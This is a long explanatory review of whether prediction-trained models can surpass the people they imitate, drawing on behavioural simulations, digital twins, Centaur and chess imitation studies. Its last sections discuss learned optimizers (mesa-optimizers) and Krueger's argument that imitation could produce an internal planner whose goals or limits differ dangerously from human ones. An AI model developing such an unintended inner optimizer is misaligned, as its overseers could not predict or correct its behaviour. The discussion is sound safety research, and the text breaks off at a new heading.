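In the lottery data, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and value gains and losses differently, predicts these answers almost as well as the lookup table, using four adjustable numbers. Most of the remaining error arises because students priced the same lottery differently, while both methods make one prediction for everyone. Researchers then sorted students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries. This extra information about each student raised the limit on accuracy and cut the table's error to about 55, though on a smaller set of people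 and lotteries.

In the theory for the games, people reason to different depths about their opponents. But in every game in the data, the theory's prediction was the action with the best average payoff against an opponent who chooses at random. In one game, the three actions would earn an average of 40, 33 and 63 points, so the theory predicts the third. This rule doesn't take the opponent's payoffs into account, yet it achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement, and nearly all of it when one action's average payoff is far above the others'.

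In the coin-flip task, people made up sequences of eight flips that were supposed to look random, and the goal was to predict the eighth from the first seven. The lookup table's probabilities were typically only about 8 points from 50 percent, so even the best predictor with this information would often be wrong. The better of two published theories achieved 14 percent of the small possible improvement, while a table that used only the number of heads so far achieved 59 percent.

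High completeness doesn't prove that a theory is right, since a flexible enough formula can fit almost any pattern. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore proposes also measuring how many patterns a theory rules out. But *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists studies in which several other economic models were also nearly complete, for other simple gambles and for average cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other.

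Machine learning can find more when the gambles are more varied. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a competition in which fairly generic learning methods, trained on 210 pairs of gambles, predicted choices better than psychological theories did. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues argue that human choices are so noisy that off-the-shelf methods need huge samples to capture them. They collected more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems, and they also recommend building assumptions suited to human behavior into the models.

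### Simulating people from what they say about themselves

Language models make it possible to use much richer information about a person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

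Early results became known for an 85 percent figure, which was the model's accuracy on the survey divided by how consistently people gave the same answers when retested. In a 2026 revision, the researchers repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it information about each person, withheld the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person would. They also removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

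| Measure | Same answer for everyone | Claude with demographics | Claude with interview and surveys | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey accuracy (%) | 59.3 | 60.4 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Personality error, scale of 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic game error, scale of 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Claude's 72.8 percent accuracy on the survey is 92 percent of the retest agreement of 79.5 percent. If answers are independent draws and questions can have more than two options, the highest achievable accuracy is between 79.5 percent and √0.795, or about 89 percent. Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 59.3 percent. By Fudenberg and colleagues' measure, Claude achieved between 45 and 67 percent of the possible improvement over that baseline, which is much less impressive than 92 percent.

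The information about each person mattered most. A smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 62.2 percent from demographics, even after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. Age, sex, region and other demographics probably can't support much better predictions. With the interviews and surveys, the same model scored 69.0 percent before this training and 75.2 percent after it, higher than Claude's score.

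A much simpler method, boosted decision trees, did nearly as well. This standard statistical technique combines many small yes-or-no rules, and it reached 72.6 percent using only demographics and answers to other survey questions. The trees matched Claude, a leading language model, without using the interviews, though they had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the target questions. As with Maia in chess, data on how people behave substituted for a great deal of general ability.

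Park and colleagues disclose that three of them founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and that a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data before founding the company but made the revisions afterward.

### Digital twins facing new questions

A digital twin is a model set up to answer as one particular person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset for building them, with answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. Twins built from it were 72 percent accurate on questions left out of their prompts, which is 88 percent of the rate at which participants' own answers matched when they were asked the same questions twice.

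Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy here means how close the prediction is to the person's answer, so predicting 6 when the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83 percent. The correlation measures how well the twins reproduce the differences between people.

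| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers instead of the model's | 62.9 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8 | 0.20 |

Building a person's digital twin from more than 500 of their answers improved accuracy by 1.4 points over using no information about the person, but did not improve it significantly over using demographics alone. The correlation between predicted and actual answers improved more. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins built from the full set of answers predict 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point on average, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

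The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, which it is if the goal is to simulate a population. If the goal is to predict individuals, a good predictor's answers should vary somewhat less, because the best single guess leaves out the random part of a person's answer. But the low correlations suggest that the twins' answers also failed to reflect real differences between people.

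Using a more capable model didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off did best overall, with a correlation of 0.23, ahead of models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Twins do better when the new questions resemble the ones used to build them. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions from the same survey. The twins' best accuracy was 78.8 percent, on the same kind of closeness scale, and their best correlation was 0.59. Part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' result probably comes from testing within one survey, where knowing someone's job makes it much easier to predict their income or working hours.

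### Centaur and the use of earlier choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. They described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. The existing models are usually small formulas designed for a single task.

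Centaur is given the instructions and the person's earlier choices in the experiment when it predicts each response. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* tests how much each contributes. Centaur still beat the specialized models without the task description, but on other tasks it did worse than them without the history of choices. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from patterns in the sequence of choices. For example, if someone has pressed the left button six times in a row, a model can predict a seventh press without information about what the buttons do.

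The critique has limits. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports a similar criticism from another team, but quotes a researcher who points out that the team tested only four tasks and that Centaur still predicts best with the full context. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data and found an average gain of 0.28 standard deviations in similarity to human behavior. The gain is modest, but it suggests that Centaur learned more than patterns specific to particular experiments.

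Predicting the next choice well doesn't guarantee a realistic simulation, just as a high move-matching score didn't guarantee strong play in chess. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted choices well on tasks from its training but struggled to reproduce human behavior when it acted as the participant. A small specialized model predicted people better than Centaur did on a card-sorting task that Centaur hadn't trained on. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics complain Centaur recalls too many digits and reacts with superhuman speed. Exceeding the participants' abilities is an error here, because the task is to match them.

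A small model may also be enough once someone knows what to look for. In one experiment, people chose between options using ratings. Centaur's creators had another language model propose a strategy people might be using, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the strategy did not. They used those cases to design a short, readable model that predicted choices as well as Centaur.

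General ability seems to matter for some kinds of prediction. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that leading general-purpose models did best at predicting individuals, while models trained specifically on behavior were strong at matching the spread of answers in a population. But the 2026 tests of Centaur also showed that the further training developers usually give language models makes them less like people, across model families and sizes, so it isn't obvious that more capable models will predict people better.

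### Predicting how lives turn out

Researchers cannot rerun a person's life to see whether an event such as dropping out of school would happen again. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams predicted six outcomes for American families that sociologists had followed since a child's birth. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) examine one of these outcomes, the child's average school grade at 15, in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. Teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child up to the age of nine, and 2,121 known outcomes to learn from. The best entry reduced the squared error by only 19 percent compared with predicting the average grade for every child.

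Better predictions could exceed that 19 percent. As with log loss, part of the remaining error can't be removed, because children with identical records get different grades, and part comes from predictions that miss the true average for children with a given record. Researchers can't separate the two with a lookup table of the average grade for each possible record, because even if all 12,942 facts in a record were yes-or-no, they would allow far more combinations than the number of people who have ever lived.

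Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, many of whose children had done much better or worse than the best entry predicted. One boy reported a grade average of 1.75 out of 4, against a prediction of 3.15. He was attending school online from the basement that term and often played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother stopped the gaming. A girl began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly. Both events happened after the records ended, so a more intelligent predictor with the same records could not have foreseen them.

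Other causes were present earlier but missing from the data. One girl did better than predicted after a childhood in which an elderly neighbor got her ready for school each morning. Another reported on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option, when they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. More detailed records might have improved these predictions, but they would also have made learning harder, because each added fact leaves fewer children with comparable records.

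There is much less evidence on how well people predict one another. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays written in childhood by people born in Britain in 1958 and found that a model's predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. But an expert assessing a child has different information from a model reading the child's essay. The simulation studies compare models with statistical baselines and the person's own retest, but not with a spouse or old friend guessing the same answers. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether these models are superhuman at predicting individuals.

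### Whether prediction took a model of the person's reasoning

Much of the gain from Park and colleagues' interviews came from facts the person had mentioned. Participants stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions during the interviews and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, if a participant says they are a full-time student, Claude can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. This takes general knowledge but no model of how the student thinks. The exact wording mattered little, since bullet-point summaries of the interviews gave 68.7 percent accuracy, compared with 69.4 percent for full transcripts. Removing a random 80 percent of the transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1 percent.

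In Kinzinger and Hartmann's tests, having the model reason before it answered improved the correlation between twins' and people's answers but not the accuracy. Giving the model a person's past answers directly, instead of a written portrait, did raise accuracy when the model had all the available information.

A model of the person's reasoning would be most likely to help in the economic games. People's choices there were fairly stable, with a retest error of 0.21, but Claude's error was 0.28, no better than predicting the average choice. Claude predicted that people would choose as if trying to earn the most more often than they did, and the interviews didn't correct this. Training Qwen on other participants' choices reduced its error to 0.24, but it did so by making Qwen predict the same answer for nearly everyone.

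Peng and colleagues found that their twins were also more rational than the people they modeled. The twins' answers reflected facts that their human counterparts didn't know, and often avoided the mistakes those people made. When a classic experiment preselected an option, the twins tended to stick with it, as people do. They didn't in a new experiment of the same kind, which suggests that their training data described the effect but they hadn't learned when people are subject to it.

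Predicting these choices may require modeling how each person weighs money against fairness, or only seeing how they behaved in similar situations. Park and colleagues suggest it could help to ask people how they would divide money in hypothetical cases and to give the model records of what they actually do.

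## Whether an imperfect predictor stays at or below human level

Nobody knows the entropy floor for human writing, but language models' losses have kept falling as developers used larger networks and more text, so earlier models can't have reached it. The dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics is therefore about systems that haven't reached the floor. It depends on which abilities such a system acquires first, and on whether those are enough for it to surpass the people it learned from.

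### Which skills lower the loss

Kulveit's point about cognitive economy implies that training favors whatever lowers the average loss most per unit of capacity. Suppose an ability to solve chess problems matters for one token in a million and saves 10 bits each time. It lowers the average loss by 0.00001 bits per token. If very common words, such as "the" and "of", make up a tenth of all tokens, predicting them slightly better, saving 0.001 bits on each, lowers the average loss by 0.0001 bits per token, ten times as much.

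A large network has room for many skills, though. If one token in a million requires the chess skill, the 15 trillion tokens on which Llama 3 trained would include 15 million that require it.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn this reasoning into a theory. They treat what a network knows as a list of separate skills, each either learned or not, and assume that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. If the *k*-th skill on the list is useful with probability *p_k*, and these probabilities follow a power law, then

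$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

*L_n* is the average loss after learning the first *n* skills, *L*_∞ is the loss after learning all of them, and α measures how quickly usefulness declines down the list. The derivation assumes that every skill saves the same number of bits when it applies. If every skill also takes the same number of parameters, a network twice as large learns twice as many skills.

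In Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, the researchers measured an exponent of about 0.083. At that rate, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only 5.6 percent but, according to the theory, doubles the number of skills. A small improvement in loss could therefore reflect many new abilities that the network rarely needs.

The theory works well on an artificial task. Michaud and colleagues gave small networks 500 different puzzles, some far more common than others. Each puzzle asked whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd number. The networks learned the puzzles roughly from most to least common. They learned each one suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

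In real text, Pythia's predictions of most tokens improved at several different model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction. Most of the average loss came from a minority of tokens, each with a loss of 5 to 10 bits. The figures don't show how much of this loss a better predictor could have avoided and how much came from the writer's free choice.

Whether a network learns a rare skill depends on more than how often the skill appears in its training data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that rereading the same text supplies no new examples of a rare skill, so the amount of distinct text limits what a network can learn even if it has spare capacity. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which networks learn skills one after another at an even pace, so a rare skill doesn't take proportionally longer, though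 the paper doesn't claim that this fully describes real networks. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also cites work in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A network that already tracks the pieces, because every chess game requires it, has less left to learn before it can solve chess problems.

Getting a few more tokens right can greatly improve a model's performance while barely lowering its loss. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* notes that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 tokens, and a single error ruins it. A model with a 0.5 percent chance of error per token succeeds 0.7 percent of the time. With a 0.1 percent chance, it succeeds 37 percent of the time, although its loss has fallen by less than 0.006 bits per token.

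### When different errors cancel

An imitator can beat its demonstrators without learning anything they don't know. Suppose five chess players each find the best move in 60 percent of positions, and a network learns to predict their moves without being able to tell the players apart. If it samples from its probabilities, it in effect copies one of the five at random, so it also finds the best move 60 percent of the time. If it always plays the most likely move, it plays the most common choice among the five, and its accuracy depends on how their mistakes overlap.

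| How the five players err | Positions in which the vote finds the best move |
|---|---|
| In the same positions, with the same wrong move | 60% |
| Independently, but always with the same wrong move in a given position | 68% |
| Independently, each with a different wrong move | At least 91% |

In the second row, three of the five players have to find the best move. In the third, two are enough, because the wrong votes are split among different moves. A single player who varied from day to day, but had a 60 percent chance of finding the best move in every position, would be even easier to beat, because that player's most likely move would always be the best one.

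Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind Allie, prove in *Transcendence* when this works. They say a model transcends its demonstrators if it outscores the best of them. In their setting, every demonstrator is equally likely to have produced any given example. An imitator that samples from perfectly learned probabilities then scores exactly the average of its demonstrators' scores, which can't exceed the best one's. To do better, it has to favor the more likely options more than the demonstrators did.

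The usual way to do this is to lower the temperature, a setting τ that reshapes the model's probabilities *p* before it samples:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's move probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, two moves with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent become 69 and 31 percent. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move.

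To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games written out as text. They trained one network only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They didn't give the networks the players' ratings, a board or the rules. Each network played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

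At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks both reached a rating of about 1500. The first network was then 450 points above the best players in its training data, and by the usual formula it would score about 93 percent against them. The researchers had to estimate Stockfish's ratings from games against the Maia bots, but the uncertainty was only around 100 points either way.

The improvement came from a few decisive positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by over 5 in some. The network still found Stockfish's preferred move in only 29.6 percent of positions, up from 22.6 percent, but it stopped making many of the blunders that decide games at that level.

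The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. The researchers think those players' errors were too alike. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who often makes mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than how often they make mistakes. In positions that came up often enough to compare, the moves in the 1500 data did vary less than those in the other two sets. This only weakly supports the explanation, because better players may vary less simply by agreeing on good moves. No network got much beyond 1500, so the limit could also lie in what a network of that size can learn about chess from text.

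Maia shows a similar pattern, with imitators of weak players playing better than the people they imitate and imitators of strong players playing worse. Cancelling out errors seems to help most when the errors are careless.

Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered reading questions better at lower temperatures. This supports the mechanism, but it compares each model with itself, not with the people who wrote its training text. A vote can only select a move that some player would have made, and Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

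### Pooling what specialists know

If people write mostly about what they understand, an imitator can surpass each of them even when it samples at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse, so each scores 60 percent on an equal mix. If the lawyer writes 80 percent of the text about law and the doctor writes 80 percent of the text about medicine, an imitator scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78 percent, in both fields. It would score 60 percent if both wrote equally about everything, and 42 percent if each wrote 80 percent of the text about the other's field.

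Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove this condition for two experts, each of whom has to write more often on the questions where they are better. The team, which includes several of the researchers behind the chess experiment, wanted to distinguish the ways an imitator can surpass its sources. They replaced the names in a large collection of real facts with invented ones, so that no model could have been trained on the facts before. They then created artificial writers, gave each a mixture of true and false beliefs, and trained GPT-2 on their writing.

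When 100 writers each had only 20 percent of the facts right but made independent mistakes, the model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly by choosing its most likely answer. The writers' errors were spread over different wrong answers, so the correct answer could be the most common even if only a fifth of the writers gave it. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the writers. In another experiment, writers knew as little as 1 percent of the facts but wrote mainly about those. With enough writers, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

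These were ideal conditions, since real people seldom make independent mistakes and don't keep so strictly to what they know. The experiments do show that an imitator can become well informed even when each demonstrator knows little. This takes a good memory and a sense of which answer is typical in which context, but no insight.

Whether an imperfect predictor counts as superhuman depends on the comparison. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four standards. A system could have a smaller error than people do on average, than the average of all their answers, than the best single person, or than whoever is best on each question. It can meet the first three by cancelling out people's errors and combining the knowledge of different specialists. The fourth is much harder, because a system that answers legal questions like a lawyer and medical questions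 like a doctor is still no better than the specialist on any question.

A model could meet that standard by combining what different people know. If one writer knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model that learned both facts could identify the birthplace of the company's founder, although neither writer could. Abreu and colleagues tested this with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 after it had learned the individual facts almost perfectly. They also gave it 80,000 examples that combined facts known to a single writer, so it had plenty of practice with this kind of question.

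On combinations that no writer knew, the model was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut based on which answers are most common. Varying the wording of the individual facts raised this to 37 percent. When the model could write down the intermediate name, it was right more than 60 percent of the time. So it had learned both facts in nearly every case, but usually failed to combine them without writing down that name. Larger models helped little in early trials.

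Cunningham gives a more natural example. GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up only 0.02 percent of its training text, about 35 million words. It could presumably state some facts in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. Such a statement would combine facts and a language that people already knew, in a way nobody had before.

### Outcomes that no writer understood

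A model trained on astronomical observations like Brahe's record of Mars might learn a cycle that no astronomer knew about. Cunningham points out that its prediction would then depend on the prompt. If a user asked where Venus will be on June 16, the model should answer as an astronomer of the time would have, mistakes included. If the prompt were the start of an observation made on June 16, the model should predict what the astronomer saw, and that prediction could be better than any astronomer's. A test made up only of questions would miss this ability.

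In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people this way. BrainBench, the neuroscience test in which models picked out real results better than specialists, is a fairly good candidate. Luo and colleagues replaced sentences with others from the same branch of neuroscience to check whether the models were relying on general familiarity with the field. Accuracy dropped significantly, so the models were also using details of the specific study. Further training on neuroscience articles from 2002 to 2022 improved one model's score.

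But beating experts at predicting outcomes doesn't take much thinking. Cunningham mentions research going back to the 1950s in which simple weighted sums of a few cues predicted better than clinicians judging from the same cues. The small GPT-2 networks that matched neuroscientists on BrainBench fit this history well. An imperfect predictor can be superhuman at forecasting a recorded outcome because it weighs many past cases consistently, which people do badly.

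A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested that a network could also surpass people by failing to imitate them. If a human error comes from a peculiarity of the brain that is hard for a network to reproduce, the network may not make that error. Limited capacity could have the same effect. A small network would learn the rules of addition, which help predict every pupil's homework, before it learned one boy's habit of forgetting to carry, which helps predict only his. It would therefore make fewer mistakes than the boy.

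### Extrapolating beyond the skill in the data

The boldest suggestion is that a model could extend a trend from weaker to stronger performance beyond the best examples in its training data. Another commenter on Nardo's post imagined giving a model the heading of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and a note that experts have thoroughly verified the proof. If the model expected such a proof to appear online one day, it might write a valid one, even if no person in its training data could.

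A heading that announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would lead the model to write a correct proof only if the model had the mathematical ability and predicted that a correct proof would follow. Most texts that announce such a proof have presumably been wrong, so a good predictor would probably continue with another wrong proof. The heading could at best bring out an ability that some other part of training had already produced.

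In practice, imitators surpass their experts more reliably in the size of the problems they can handle than in the quality of their decisions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, says that imitation learning doesn't usually aim to surpass the expert, but that an imitator can handle far larger problems than the expert could. For example, a program might work out the best delivery route for 20 addresses by slow, exact calculation. A network trained to copy its choices might plan a decent route for 2,000 addresses, which the program could never finish, even though none of the network's individual choices would be better than the program's.

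A cleaner test would be to train a network on chess players up to a certain rating and then have it play as someone much stronger. The *Transcendence* networks don't provide this test because they had no information about ratings. Jacob and colleagues predicted players above the training range better when they added search, which suggests that their network hadn't extrapolated that far on its own.

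### Shared errors and average text

Lowering the temperature can also make an imitator play worse than the average player. Suppose 60 percent of players fall for a tempting blunder in some position, and the other 40 percent find the best move. A network that samples from its predictions finds the best move 40 percent of the time, but one that always plays the most likely move never finds it. Networks also learn widely shared errors easily, because those errors help predict so much text.

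The people who know most about a subject don't always write most about it. Cunningham says that those who talk most about conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience may be the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed them as fact. It answered as an astrologer would because astrologers write most of the text on the subject.

The prompt matters for the same reason. A predictor given a careless forum post should continue it with more careless writing, even if it has also learned how an expert would write. A user can prompt for expert writing instead, if the data contain some on the subject and the model can recognize it. But a prompt can't select writing better than the best in the data.

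Human ability varies by task, though people who expect models to stop at human level and people who expect them to pass it both tend to picture that level as a single line. Machines have passed people on different tasks at different times. By Cunningham's count, they passed the best people at arithmetic in 1642, at backgammon in 1979 and at Go in 2016. On some tasks, such as saying what a sentence means to most readers, people's judgment defines the right answer, so a system can at best match it.

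Language models are just as uneven. The early ones that Shlegeris and colleagues tested predicted the next token better than people did but couldn't yet write a coherent page. A model trained only to predict may have far broader knowledge than any person, match a specialist on most individual questions, and do much worse than a careful student on a problem that takes ten steps of reasoning, none of them written down.

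### Prediction alone and later training

The strongest systems of 2026 have all been trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction, so their successes don't show what prediction alone can do. Base models, which are trained only to predict, provide better evidence. They scored higher than their chatbot versions on BrainBench, so at least that superhuman result came from prediction, but BrainBench is itself a prediction task. For mathematics and programming, researchers have had to ask how much of a finished system's ability was already in its base model.

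The training rewards a model when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. To test whether this adds ability, the paper compares the base model with the trained one by pass@*k*, the share of problems on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the base model solves a problem on 1 percent of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 percent.

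*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the result that started the debate, which Yue and colleagues published in 2025. Standard reinforcement learning often improved a model's first attempt, but with many attempts the base model did as well or better. On this reading, the training mostly makes the model more likely to give good answers it could already give, because a model that never solves a problem during training gets no reward to learn from. The training can even remove some rare solutions by making the model's answers less varied.

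The 2026 paper argues that a curriculum, which sets the order of the model's training problems, can get past this limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities, and cites several studies in which it substantially improved pass@*k*. According to this paper, the model practices small steps it can already do some of the time, then combines them into long chains of reasoning that the base model never produced.

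The two sides can look at the same model and disagree because training can make a seemingly impossible problem solvable without teaching the model any step it couldn't already take. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It completes all ten with probability 0.3^10, or about once in 170,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the chance of completing all ten rises to 35 percent.

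Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the answer affects how much can be credited to prediction alone. Although the base model had everything the solution required, nobody could have obtained the solution from it in practice without 170,000 attempts and a way to recognize the right one. Many attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly, so a high pass@*k* on problems with short answers can overstate what the base model understands.

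Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that about half of the benefit of reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning itself and half from the additional text they write before answering. This split is uncertain because the trained model wrote about twice as much as the base model even with its reasoning mode switched off.

The comparisons mostly use problems that people wrote and had already solved, so they can show how far a base model's ability extends beyond its first attempt, but not whether it exceeds that of the best people. The evidence that training on prediction alone can produce ability beyond the best people is still strongest for forecasting recorded outcomes and for breadth of knowledge, and much weaker for long chains of reasoning.

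## Whether imitating people who plan produces a planner inside the model

Prediction accuracy doesn't show whether a network is a learned optimizer, meaning one that searches internally for options that score well on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for such a network, with the added condition that the objective is represented inside it.

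The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't meet the definition because only its designer searched for a way to do that. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that a learned optimizer is the network itself running a search, not a small agent inside it. Many of the arguments about imitation make the stronger assumption that such an inner agent exists.

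### When training favors search

Training can store good responses in a network's parameters, or it can give the network a method for finding them as needed. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. Training supplies *P* bits in total, and the network faces *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. Building a search worth *x* bits uses up *f*(*x*) of the training, and the rest is split among the situations. Each situation then gets

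$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, divided equally among the kinds of situation a model must handle, and that learning to search uses 500 of them but is worth 10 bits in every kind. With ten kinds, each gets 100 bits without search and 60 with it. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 1 bit without search and 10.5 with it. Search is better when there are more than 50 kinds, so varied data favor it, and human writing is extremely varied.

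Hubinger and colleagues expect a bias toward simple programs to favor search, because one search procedure can replace a long list of responses. They also think predicting people may encourage search, because people often plan, and a system that can reason about their planning could probably use the same machinery to plan for itself.

Other conditions make search less likely. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half a search procedure may be useless. A limit on running time, such as the fixed number of steps in a forward pass, favors stored rules of thumb, so search is easier in a chain of thought than inside a single pass. The effects of all these conditions are hypotheses, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely a learned optimizer is.

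### Krueger's argument

Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that imitating human decisions is especially likely to produce a learned optimizer. In his view, if a flexible model with a bias toward simple explanations learns to imitate human decisions well, it should learn an approximation of the process behind them, which includes planning. But it probably won't learn that process exactly, so its planner might differ from the human one in dangerous ways. For example, a model imitating a person who plans only a few steps ahead might learn a planner that looks ahead without limit.

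Krueger expects the model to err toward planning better than the people it imitates, because a planner without human limits is presumably simpler to describe, and a bias toward simplicity would favor it. "Take the shortest way to the exit" is a shorter instruction than one that also explains how far ahead people look and what they do when they can't see far enough.

He was quite uncertain how much this matters. Small errors in imitation may be harmless, and developers could use only kinds of models that don't plan. He also noted that people may act on information the model lacks, so the model's solution could look very different from theirs.

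### Describing routes through a maze

Suppose people walk through a series of new mazes. A predictor gets the map of each maze and has to predict which of two ways a person takes at each junction. Everyone wants to reach the exit but looks only ten junctions ahead. At 90 percent of junctions, this is far enough to tell which way is shorter, and people always take it. At the other 10 percent they can't tell, so they take the longer way half the time.

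The best explanation, as in Finzi and colleagues' work, is the one that minimizes program length plus log loss. The program lengths below are invented, but the losses follow from how the people behave.

- A table lists the turn taken at each junction. Each entry takes 1 bit and is never useful again, because every maze is new.
- A shortest-path rule, with the exit as its goal and an allowance for 5 percent errors, takes 500 bits. Its loss is 0.286 bits per turn.
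- The same rule, limited to looking ten junctions ahead, takes 800 bits. Its loss is 0.1 bits per turn, since it is uncertain only where people are.

| Turns recorded | Table | Shortest-path rule | Rule with the human limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 529 | 810 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 786 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,364 | 1,800 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 29,140 | 10,800 |

The table has the lowest total up to about 700 turns, and the unlimited planner has the lowest from then until about 1,600. After that, the planner with the human limit has the lowest total, because describing the limit takes 300 extra bits but saves 0.186 bits per turn.

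The rarer a lapse is, the more data a predictor needs before describing the lapse saves more bits than the description takes. If a lapse takes 300 bits to describe and describing it saves 1 bit in every 100,000 decisions, the predictor needs 30 million decisions to break even. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so they have enough data to learn many human limits, as long as those limits show up in the data.

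The ten-junction limit might not show up in the training data. If all the training mazes are so small that looking ten junctions ahead is always enough, both planners predict every turn correctly, and the unlimited one keeps its 300-bit advantage however much data there is. Their predictions would differ only when somebody used the model in a larger maze.

The example also leaves out ways a network could predict turns without search. A 100-bit rule of thumb, such as heading roughly toward the exit, might predict 80 percent of turns, and it would then have the lowest total between about 360 and 920 turns. A short program can also be slow to run. A transformer probably can't find a route through an arbitrarily large map in a single pass, so the human limit may make the search easier for a network even though it makes the program longer. This weakens Krueger's assumption that the unlimited planner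 is simpler to learn.

### Whether the data rule out superhuman planning

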